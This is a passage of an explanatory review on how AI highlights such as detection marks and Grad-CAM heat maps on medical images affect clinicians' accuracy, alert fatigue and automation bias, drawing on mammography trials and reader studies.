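# Showing Clinicians What the AI Highlighted: Evidence on Diagnosis, Missed Findings and Alert Fatigue

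## What clinicians are shown and what can go wrong

Artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses medical images and records often highlights for clinicians the part of the image or record that led to its output. The highlight may be a box on an X-ray, an outline or patch of colour on a scan, or a tinted phrase in a patient's notes. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, know highlights from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious locations. Older CAD systems predate deep learning, the technique behind most current image AI. Researchers disagree about the effects of highlights, which may help clinicians find disease and catch the software's mistakes, but may also wear out their attention, slow their work and make them more likely to miss anything not highlighted.

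### One mammogram, several displays

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how radiologists used AI to read mammograms (breast X-rays) in MASAI, a randomised trial within the Swedish screening programme. Software called Transpara gave each examination an overall risk score from 1 to 10. The radiologist saw that score in the worklist and again on the image monitor, then read the images without marks. Marks, each with its own score from 1 to 98, became available only after this first reading, and only if the examination had scored 8, 9 or 10. About 70% of examinations therefore never showed a mark. Lång and colleagues chose this setup for the marks because they thought that marks could disturb the reading and add false alarms.

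Other displays show more. Transpara can mark up to two findings per picture, using a diamond for calcifications (specks of calcium) and a circle for soft-tissue findings, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*. Insight, made by the Korean company Lunit, gives a percentage for each breast and a grey-scale heat map. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* describes that map as a line around the suspicious area, with a thickness that varies with the probability of cancer. MammoScreen 3 scores every finding, each breast and the whole case. It can also fill in a draft report with the type of lesion and its position, including the distance from the nipple, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance file for the product (FDA, 2024).

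Displays also differ in timing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German study PRAIM, in which the software put a "normal" tag on examinations it rated as very unlikely to show cancer. For the most suspicious examinations, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then judged such an examination unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspected location, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) summarises ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists did not see its results, so highlights could neither help nor harm their own reading.

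### Detection marks and explanations

A box on a mammogram may be a detection mark, which is the software's output and marks a place for the clinician to look. Or it may be an explanation, which shows what in the image led the model (the trained program) to its answer. The most common explanation in radiology is the heat map, or saliency map, a coloured overlay on the regions that most affected the output. Software usually computes it after the model has produced its answer.

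A biopsy can prove a detection mark wrong, but it cannot show whether an explanation is correct, because the mark is a claim about the patient and the explanation is a claim about the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, separates plausible explanations, which match what a clinician would expect, from faithful ones, which reflect the computation that the model performed. In the review's example of how the two can differ, some models built to detect a collapsed lung relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. A heat map highlighting the drain would be a faithful explanation of a worthless answer, while a detection mark on the same drain would be an error.

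In practice, the two are not kept separate. Lunit's heat map is the detection output. The review uses "saliency map" for the warm-coloured patch that shows where software detected a nodule on a chest scan. American device rules, set out in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), do not distinguish them either. They define one class of software by its ability to "mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct the clinicians' attention", whatever the highlight is for. Triage software, which notifies clinicians of urgent cases, may not point to a location.

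Detection marks and explanation highlights both draw the eye to one spot, so findings about attention may apply to both. Findings about trust carry over less well, because a clinician who mistakes a detection mark for an explanation will believe it shows how the software reached its result, when it shows only the result.

### Counting right and wrong marks

Suppose that software analyses 100 mammograms, 20 with one cancer each and 80 with none, and places at most one mark on each.

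| | Cancer (20) | No cancer (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | 16 true positives | 8 false positives |
| No mark | 4 false negatives | 72 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the software marks, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free mammograms that it leaves unmarked, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Researchers compute both figures the same way for radiologists, but they count decisions to recall a woman for further tests instead of marks.

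The table counts whole examinations, which can overstate the software's sensitivity. If one of the 16 marks sat on harmless tissue while the cancer lay elsewhere in the breast, sensitivity would still be 80% when counted by examination, but 75% when counted by location. Counting by location is the relevant method for a study of highlights, since a misplaced mark directs the reader to the wrong tissue. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection* treats such a mark as a false positive, even though the woman has cancer.

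Both figures also depend on a threshold. The model gives each examination a score, and someone has to decide which scores produce a mark. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a threshold of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, chosen earlier to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. With a lower threshold, the invented software might mark 18 of the 20 cancers and 20 of the 80 healthy cases, which would raise sensitivity to 90% and lower specificity to 75%.

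The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds, with sensitivity on one axis and the false-positive rate on the other. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number, the chance that a randomly chosen case with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. The 100 mammograms allow 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the case with cancer has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90.

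An AI tool with a high AUC can show clinicians many false alarms or few, depending on its threshold. Transpara 2.1.0 had an AUC of 0.960 on ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, according to the FDA's 2024 clearance file. Its sensitivity was 97.4% with the threshold set for 70% specificity, 95.2% at 80% specificity, and 80.8% at 97% specificity. Moving from the loosest of these settings to the strictest cuts the share of healthy women with a false alarm from 30% to 3%, but lowers sensitivity by about 17 percentage points.

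Cancer is also far rarer in screening than in the invented set. Radiologists in MASAI's AI group found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women. Among 1,000 women of whom 6 have cancer, software with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce about 5 true marks and 99 false ones. A radiologist would be right to dismiss most of those marks, so it is hard to tell whether dismissals reflect good judgement or alert fatigue.

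### Three harms, and automation bias

Alert fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses to alerts after repeated exposure to them. For example, radiologists might act on 90% of correct alerts in their first week and 70% in their twelfth, while the alerts and patients stay much the same. A single override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, cannot show this decline. Radiologists in PRAIM saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, an override rate of 52%. Of the alerts shown, 204 (about 9%) were accepted and followed by a cancer diagnosis. Without a breakdown by week or month, these totals cannot distinguish alert fatigue from good judgment about which alerts to dismiss.

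Information overload arises when a single case holds more information than the clinician can use in the time available. It doesn't depend on earlier cases, so it could appear in the first case of the morning. The sign would be that clinicians read the same cases less well with the extra display, or more slowly with no improvement. Extra time alone is weak evidence. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes. On the images where the box correctly marked a lesion, reading took 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes, but all three radiologists also became more accurate. A display can also add almost no reading time. In one mammography experiment that the European Society of Breast Imaging cites in *ESR Essentials* (2025), AI support raised accuracy slightly, and average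 reading times with and without it were within three seconds of each other, at just under two and a half minutes. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that triggered the alert and 30 seconds for those with neither tag nor alert, but the alert examinations were the most suspicious ones, and radiologists would probably have spent longer on many of them anyway.

Neglect of unmarked areas means that a reader misses more findings in those areas with the software than without it. An overall score can hide this. Suppose the software marks 16 of 20 cancers. Working alone, a radiologist finds 11 of those 16 and 3 of the other 4. With the marks on the screen, she finds 15 of the 16 but only 1 of the 4. A study that reported only overall sensitivity would show a gain, from 14 cancers found to 16, but not the drop from 3 to 1 among the unmarked cancers.

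Matsumoto and colleagues placed the boxes by hand to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and left 12 images with a lesion but no box. Results varied widely among the three radiologists. One found 8 of those 12 lesions without the display and 2 with it, while the other two found slightly more with it, going from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7. Three readers and 12 images are too few to establish a general effect, and every reader saw the version with boxes first, so the order may have affected the results.

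Automation bias is following a machine's output, or lack of output, despite contrary evidence that the person could have used. It is broader than neglect because it includes acting on a false mark. The radiologist who missed the unboxed lesions did this too, reading 7 of 12 healthy images correctly without a box but 2 of the 12 with a misplaced one. In dentistry, *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (2026) reports that AI support pulled clinicians' judgements towards the AI's detections and raised their confidence even where they were wrong.

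Automation bias and neglect of unmarked areas overlap when a reader sees something suspicious but dismisses it because the software has not marked it. A reader who looks at the mark and never at the rest of the image has neglected an unmarked area without deferring to the software. Readers can also defer to software when no location is involved. PRAIM's "normal" tag, for example, applies to a whole examination. Radiologists using the AI display found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with that tag, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where the software had computed the same rating but nobody saw it, radiologists found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Automation bias could explain the difference, but so could chance, with only 45 cancers in all, or the way radiologists in PRAIM chose which examinations to read with the AI.

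Clinicians can agree with software without relying on it too much. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, calls reliance calibrated when the clinician forms a view first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. His review found that readers' accuracy dropped sharply when AI suggestions were wrong or the AI had missed a cancer, though he notes that evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies.

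### Separating the answer from the highlight

In most studies, it is impossible to tell whether a highlight caused the observed result. The FDA's file on MammoScreen 3 is a typical example. It describes a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. The 23 radiologists read 240 mammograms with and without the software, and their average AUC was 0.871 with it and 0.797 without it. The software showed them marks and scores together, so the gain cannot be attributed to either alone. In the MASAI trial, the software also decided whether one radiologist or two would read each examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% with standard reading, with a specificity of 98.5% in both.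 These results are strong evidence for the whole procedure, but they do not show how much the marks contributed.

The advice effect is the change in clinicians' decisions caused by seeing the AI's answer or score. The highlight effect is the further change caused by adding a highlight to that answer. To measure the two effects separately, an experiment needs three arms: no AI, the AI's answer alone, and the AI's answer with the highlight. Comparing the first two arms gives the advice effect, and comparing the last two gives the highlight effect.

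In the invented set, radiologists working alone found 14 of 20 cancers, and with the full display they found 16. If they found 17 in a third arm that showed only a score for each examination, the advice effect would be a gain of 3 cancers and the highlight effect a loss of 1. A study without that arm would show only a gain of 2, and readers might well credit it to the highlights. Researchers also need to split results by whether the AI was right, because highlights could help when it is right and do harm when it is wrong, and an average would hide both effects.

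The middle arm is easier to build for explanations than for detection marks. With an explanation, researchers can show the full diagnosis and then add the heat map. With a detection mark, the location is part of the answer, so the closest they can get is to show a score for the whole case. The highlight effect then measures what knowing the location adds.

There are three views on what such comparisons will show. Supporters say highlights help clinicians find more disease and check the AI's answer themselves by showing them the location. Critics say highlights mislead clinicians by making wrong answers more convincing and drawing attention away from everything unmarked. Others think the same AI answer can help or harm depending on the form of the highlight, when it appears and how often.

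## The case for showing highlights

Supporters of highlights start from the fact that clinicians miss disease that is visible in the image. In breast screening, the evidence comes from interval cancers, which are found after a negative screen and usually before the next one is due. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Those signs are easier to spot when the reader knows that a cancer followed, so the share that a radiologist could realistically have caught is probably lower. Software seems able to pick out some of these cases. In retrospective studies of the Transpara version used in MASAI, 45% of interval cancers came from the 10% of examinations with the highest risk scores.

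A radiologist may miss a visible lesion because she never looks at it, or because she looks at it and takes it for normal tissue. A mark can draw her eyes to the lesion in the first case and give her a reason to look again in the second. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a study in which radiologists with AI support gave more of their attention to suspicious areas.

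Highlights can also help doctors check the software's advice. If software gives a chest X-ray a score of 85 out of 100 for a collapsed lung, the score alone gives the doctor nothing to inspect. If the software also puts an arrow on the supposed edge of the lung, she can zoom in and may see that the "edge" is a fold of skin, which gives her a good reason to reject the advice. This doesn't help with lesions the software misses, because it doesn't mark them.

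Supporters conclude that highlights should make clinicians more accurate and wrong advice easier to discard. If so, highlights should help whether the AI is right or wrong. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, describe the hope that visual annotations will reduce over-reliance on AI, but they also cite earlier research in which explanations made people trust advice more even when it was incorrect.

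### When only the highlight changes

Gaube and colleagues tested the effect of highlights directly with 223 physicians in the United States and Canada. The group included 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Each physician reviewed eight cases online. Each case included a short patient history, a chest X-ray, and written advice that gave the findings and the main diagnosis. On four of the X-rays, chosen at random, arrows also pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on.

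About half of the physicians read that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and the others read that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. In fact, a senior radiologist on the research team wrote the advice and added the arrows without using AI. Six other radiologists tested the material beforehand.

All the advice was correct, and the researchers scored physicians as accurate when they said they agreed with the diagnosis and inaccurate when they said they disagreed. They analysed six of the eight cases. One of the excluded X-rays was normal, so it had nothing to point at, and a technical fault left the arrows off the other.

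The doctors in internal and emergency medicine were 5.66 percentage points more accurate with arrows (p = 0.042). If the arrows had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. Radiologists gained 3.41 points, which was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.120).

These figures do not show that arrows help only non-radiologists, because the two gains are close in size and the main statistical model did not test whether the arrows' effect differed between the groups. The study also had fewer than the planned 128 physicians in each group, so it could have missed a small effect. Radiologists had less room to improve, since they were right 88% of the time when they saw no arrows and the advice was attributed to a radiologist. On the one case that physicians often got wrong, the arrows seemed to help radiologists substantially as well.

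Gaube and colleagues offer another explanation for the smaller gain. A trained radiologist may already know from the written findings where to look. If so, a highlight helps less when the text beside it is good, and more when the reader cannot easily find the "left lower lobe" on the image.

The arrows also appear to have helped less when the advice was labelled as AI. When it was labelled as a radiologist's, they multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the number right divided by the number wrong) by 2.30. For advice labelled as AI, the same model gives a factor of about 1.3 (2.30 multiplied by an interaction term of 0.57). Chance could explain the difference between the labels (p = 0.139), but 2.30 is the wrong figure to quote for highlights on AI advice.

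It is also unclear whether the physicians used the arrows to check the diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues expected the arrows to make physicians more confident in accepting or rejecting it, but confidence barely changed in either group. The non-radiologists did rate the advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale when it came with arrows.

The biggest limitation is that a physician who agreed with all the advice would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians see the disease or only made them more willing to agree, and there is no way to distinguish these effects from the scores. If the advice had been wrong, the same willingness to agree would have lowered accuracy. Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out wrong advice, partly because one or two mistakes in only eight cases might have led physicians to disregard the adviser entirely. Their earlier experiment with the same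 cases did include wrong advice, and physicians often failed to dismiss it.

### Reading the same images twice

In one lung cancer study, radiologists were faster and more accurate when they reread scans with heat maps. Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, trained a model to sort computed tomography (CT) images, which are cross-sections built from X-rays, into cancer and non-cancer. They produced the heat maps with a common method called Grad-CAM. Three radiologists read 912 images without the heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, equivalent to a drop from about 30 errors to one in 912 images, and their reading time fell by about 25%.

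The order of the readings undermines the comparison. The radiologists had already seen every image once before they saw the heat maps. They may have remembered the difficult ones, and most people get faster at a task the second time, even without help. A fairer design would have shown half of the images with heat maps first and left several weeks between the two readings. In Matsumoto and colleagues' chest X-ray study, where the boxes came first, practice would have favored the reading without them.

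The model was also nearly perfect on these images, missing 7 of the 456 cancer images and raising no false alarms on the 456 non-cancer images. A reader who copied its answers would have scored 99.2%, so radiologists could have achieved almost all of the improvement without checking any highlighted region. A heat map can reveal the model's answer if it looks different on cancer and non-cancer images, and the study had no arm in which radiologists saw the answer without the map. The gain therefore combines the effects of the model's advice, the highlights and practice, in unknown proportions.

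If each radiologist made about one error with the heat maps, each must have read at least six of the model's seven missed images correctly, so they weren't just copying the model. This favours the supporters, although the radiologists may well have read those images correctly the first time too.

The 912 images came from 24 patients, with 38 images each. Neighbouring images of the same lung look much alike, so the set provides less evidence than 912 independent images would. Half of the images counted as cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary practice. The radiologists also made so few mistakes unaided that there was little to correct.

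Nady and colleagues also measured whether the heat maps pointed to the right place, which matters if readers are to check them. They compared the highlighted regions with radiologists' outlines of the lesions. On average, the overlap was 72% of the total area the two covered together. The maps scored 91% on a test of whether their strongest point fell inside the lesion, so even with a classifier this accurate, that point was sometimes outside. The lesions that the maps missed or showed too faintly were typically under 3 mm across, or pale nodules near the edge of the lung, which are the ones a reader would most want help with.

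*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* describes an experiment with the same fixed order but a much harder task. Twenty physicians each assessed ten real patients with lung cancer and predicted, among other things, whether the disease would come under control. They answered first alone, then with a model's prediction and a breakdown of the factors behind it. Their accuracy in predicting disease control rose from 57% to 65% and their sensitivity from 72% to 87%, while specificity fell slightly. With accuracy at only 65%, the physicians cannot have been copying a near-perfect model. But they again had a second attempt at the same cases, and they received the prediction and the explanation together, so the gain is weak evidence that the explanation itself helped.

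### Marks in routine screening

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a highlight from the effect of the AI's answer, but they use few cases and nobody's treatment depends on the result. Screening trials include many real patients, but they can't easily separate the two effects. Sánchez finds the evidence for AI strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested it in randomised trials.

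The most important evidence for supporters comes from MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published its main result in *The Lancet*, covering about 105,900 women. During follow-up, doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group with standard reading by two radiologists.

The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers with AI-supported reading compared with standard reading. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just below the 20% limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is too strong,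 because a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

Even if the supporters are right, the difference should be small. If 20–30% of interval cancers were visible at the earlier screening, detecting all of those would have prevented roughly 0.35 to 0.53 of the 1.76 cancers per 1,000 in the standard group. The observed difference was 0.21 per 1,000, which is hard to distinguish from chance even in a trial of this size.

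The evidence on sensitivity is firmer. Sensitivity was about 7 percentage points higher in the AI group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031) that held across age groups and breast densities. It held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer at stage T2 or above, which broadly means larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, so they only suggest a benefit.

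It is unclear how much of this is due to the marks. Radiologists could see them only after a first reading without them, and only on the roughly 30% of examinations with a risk score of 8 or more. Even on those examinations, the software marked a finding only if the finding's own score was above 42 out of 98. On all the others, the software showed only the risk score.

The number of readers differed too. In the AI group, two radiologists read each examination with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others. According to Lång and colleagues, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could do these single readings. The software also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and the radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

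The instruction to send the riskiest 1% of women for further tests could have mattered a good deal, because such a rule could raise sensitivity even if no images were marked. In the interim analysis, 1% of the AI group was about 400 women, and the radiologists recalled 861 women in total. Lång and colleagues do not report there how many of those recalled were in the riskiest 1%.

Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader did, so removing the second reader from nine in ten examinations should have lowered detection. Yet in the interim analysis, 6.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group (p = 0.052), with 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group. The marks may explain most of this difference or none of it. To find out, researchers would need to use the same scores, triage and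 recall rule in both groups and hide the marks in one.

Highlights are also expected to help most where readers have less specialist training, and American breast screening offers a way to test this. General radiologists read about 70% of screening mammograms in the United States, according to *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), a statement from the software company DeepHealth. The company's researchers compared general radiologists with breast imaging specialists before and after five radiology practices adopted its software. McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025) first presented the results at a conference, in *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance*, and the full study appeared in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026.

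*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study covering 577,742 examinations, 60 general radiologists and 35 specialists. The software drew boxes around suspicious lesions and assigned each examination to one of four categories of suspicion. General radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before adopting the software and 4.99 after. The specialists' rate rose from 4.47 to 4.76, which was not statistically significant. The general radiologists also recalled more women, 10.40% instead of 9.06%, or roughly 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. The share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%, so the extra recalls were not simply due to radiologists becoming more cautious overall.

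Besides showing boxes, the software sent images to a breast imaging specialist when the AI rated an examination as suspicious enough but the radiologist had not recalled the woman. If the specialist agreed with the AI, the two radiologists discussed the case, and the original one decided whether to recall the woman. A specialist may therefore have spotted some of the extra cancers credited to general radiologists. The radiologists also knew about this review, which McCabe and colleagues acknowledge may have changed how many women they recalled.

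Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, analysed the same deployment for both kinds of radiologist together. Specialists did the extra review on 16,763 examinations, or 8.0% of the total, and the researchers report that they could not separate its effect from that of the boxes. Radiologists also had marks from an older, non-AI CAD system in both periods. The study therefore compared the older marks with a combination of new marks, categories and extra review, and neither period was free of marks.

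Because this was a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed between the earlier period (September 2021 to May 2022) and the later one (August to December 2022) could have affected the results. The researchers adjusted for differences in patients and radiologists, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it. They also had no data on interval cancers, so they could not count the cancers that radiologists missed. Most of the researchers work for DeepHealth or own shares in it.

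An earlier reader study of the same software avoids the problem of the specialist review because it did not include one. Louis and colleagues report that sensitivity was 80.8% without the software and 89.6% with it, while specificity stayed about the same. Radiology Business reports AUC gains of 0.08 for general radiologists and 0.05 for specialists. These gains fit the idea that highlights help all readers, especially less specialised ones. But the readers saw the boxes and the categories of suspicion together, and a category alone might have prompted them to take a second look.

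### Which results belong to the highlight

Only the experiment by Gaube and colleagues held the advice constant while changing the highlight. In all the other studies, something else changed along with the highlight.

| Study | What changed | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Arrows added to the same written advice | Highlight effect, for correct advice only |
| Nady and colleagues | Heat maps added, on a second reading | AI package plus practice |
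| *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* | Prediction and explanation added, on a second attempt | AI package plus practice |
| Gommers and colleagues | Scores, marks, number of readers and recall rule | Whole screening procedure |
| McCabe and colleagues | Boxes, categories and specialist review added to older CAD | Whole workflow, across two periods |
| Reader study described by Radiology Business | Boxes and categories added | AI package |

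The package results are still useful to a screening programme deciding whether to adopt the same system with the same rules, but much less useful to a hospital that already has the software and is deciding whether to switch the marks on. The direct evidence for switching them on comes from six chest X-rays with arrows placed by a radiologist. None of these studies showed clinicians the same wrong answer with and without a highlight to test the supporters' claim that highlights make wrong advice easier to discard.

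## The case against showing highlights

Critics dispute supporters' hope that a highlight will give clinicians something to check, arguing that a heat map cannot do this even when it marks the right spot. The best-known version of their argument is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, which Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. Critics can also point out that American radiologists read mammograms with CAD marks for years, and large studies found little or no benefit.

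### Where, but not why

Ghassemi and colleagues first argue that a heat map shows which region influenced the output, but not what in that region mattered or how the model used it. Suppose the map for "pneumonia" is hottest over the lower part of one lung. That region contains the cloudy tissue a doctor would call pneumonia, but also blood vessels, part of the heart's outline and a fine texture that depends on the X-ray machine. Any of these could have produced the answer. Nasarian, Alizadehsani and colleagues (2023) likewise note in *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* that a map does not show whether an anomaly, a shape or a technical detail drove the decision.

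*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of a dog photograph whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" could be essentially the same. A map that fits two incompatible labels equally well cannot explain why the model produced either one.

Even a heat map that looks ideal can fail to explain the model's diagnosis. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a model trained to classify lung scans as benign or malignant, with 86% accuracy. Its attention maps, a type of heat map, highlighted the lung nodules but did not show which part of a nodule the model had used. A clinician might well be satisfied with such a map, but nodules can be benign or malignant, so highlighting one cannot explain why the model called it malignant.

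Critics also argue that readers have to supply the missing reason for a highlight themselves, and tend to choose one that flatters the model. A doctor who sees a warm-coloured patch over cloudy lung tissue will probably assume that the model recognised pneumonia, because that is what she would have looked for herself. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper that Ghassemi co-wrote, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call this confirmation bias, and say that pathologists fill the gaps in ambiguous maps with their own assumptions and credit the software with human-like reasoning. The models that relied on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung show how this could go wrong. A drain sits close to the lung it treats, so a blurred patch could cover both, and the reader would assume that the model had relied on the lung.

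Critics conclude that a heat map cannot validate a single decision. Their disagreement with supporters is partly about how often wrong answers come with plausible maps, which researchers can measure. In an invented example, software gives 100 positive answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the heat map highlights something plausible for 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. A doctor who sees a plausible map should then raise her confidence in the answer only from 80% to 83% (76 out of 92). If only 4 of the 20 wrong answers came with plausible maps, her confidence should rise to 95% (76 out of 80), and the supporters would be right.

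In the first of these versions, an implausible map is more informative than a plausible one, because only 4 of the 8 answers with an implausible map are right. This fits the view in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* that heat maps are better at exposing a model's wrong focus than at explaining its answers. Researchers who reviewed models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays found that many used features outside the lungs. One was the marker that staff add to X-rays taken with a portable machine, which they tend to use for sicker patients. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts among the other irrelevant features that maps can highlight. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find such problems across many cases, but they object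 to giving a doctor a single map as a reason to trust a single answer.

### What a location is still good for

Supporters can accept most of these objections and still want highlights on the screen. A radiologist searching for a small nodule does not need to know how the software found it. Once a mark shows her the right place, she can examine the patient's image herself and make a judgement without relying on the model's reasoning. The objection that highlights show where but not why is therefore weak against a detection mark, which is not meant to give a reason.

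Highlights help only if the reader has trouble finding where to look. Afroogh and colleagues describe a radiologist who has already seen a breast lesion and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A good heat map highlights the same lesion and adds nothing to that decision. Highlights are also of little use when the reader does not know what to look for in the highlighted area. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians examined heat maps from a model that inferred a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram, which doctors do not know how to do. They could not identify any clinically meaningful part of the heartbeat that the model consistently responded to.

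*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations in general but concedes much of the critics' point about images. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so when software highlights a kidney-shaped area, nobody can be sure that it relied on the kidney's shape. Cinà and colleagues think health records are different, because a doctor who sees a patient's glucose level highlighted knows what glucose is and can judge whether it makes sense as a reason. They compare the problem of confirmation bias to the misuse of p-values, which is common among researchers but has not led anyone to abandon significance tests, and argue that the remedy for both is better training. They also expect doctors to weigh an explanation alongside test results and other evidence instead of treating it as proof.

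The reply about glucose is stronger than the one about training. A radiologist can learn in training that a heat map may mislead her, but she still can't tell which of several features under the patch the model used, because the screen doesn't show that. The case for heat maps on images therefore depends mainly on whether they accurately show radiologists where to look.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

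Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in medical imaging. These networks pass small filters over the image in a series of layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the image contains the pattern the filter detects. The grids usually shrink in later layers, so the last feature maps, which capture complex patterns, have few cells.

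Grad-CAM takes these last feature maps and one of the model's scores, for example the score for "nodule". For every cell, it computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients across each feature map to give that map a single weight. Then it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

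αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the score, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, Z is the number of cells in each map, αₖ is the weight of map k, and H is the heat map.

A tiny network might have two feature maps of four cells each in its last layer. Map 1's gradients are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so its weight, their average, is 0.5. Map 2's gradients are −0.1, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.25. Because that weight is negative, a strong response in map 2 counts against a nodule.

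| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The software stretches this two-by-two grid over the whole image and colours it, so the top left quarter turns red. The result doesn't show which pattern map 1 responds to, which is the "why" that critics say is missing. The bottom left cell had the strongest evidence against a nodule, but it looks the same as the top right cell, where the evidence for and against cancelled out.

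Real grids are larger but still coarse. A typical Grad-CAM grid has 14 × 14 cells, and a chest X-ray is often about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, so each cell covers a square roughly 143 pixels wide. A lesion 40 pixels across fills less than a tenth of that square. The software also blends the colours of neighbouring cells when it stretches the grid, so the lesion appears as a broad patch that also covers healthy tissue. A sharper monitor would not help, because the last layer holds only one number per feature map for each square.

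### How accurate the maps are

Researchers have measured how much this blurring matters. The study behind the CheXlocalize benchmark was the first to compare heat maps with human experts across several chest X-ray findings, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led the work, according to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists then independently outlined the same findings, which showed how closely the two groups agreed.

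The team scored seven heat-map methods and the second group of radiologists against the first group's outlines. It measured overlap and hit rate, as Nady and colleagues did for their lung cancer maps. The hit rate was how often a map's hottest point, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside the outline.

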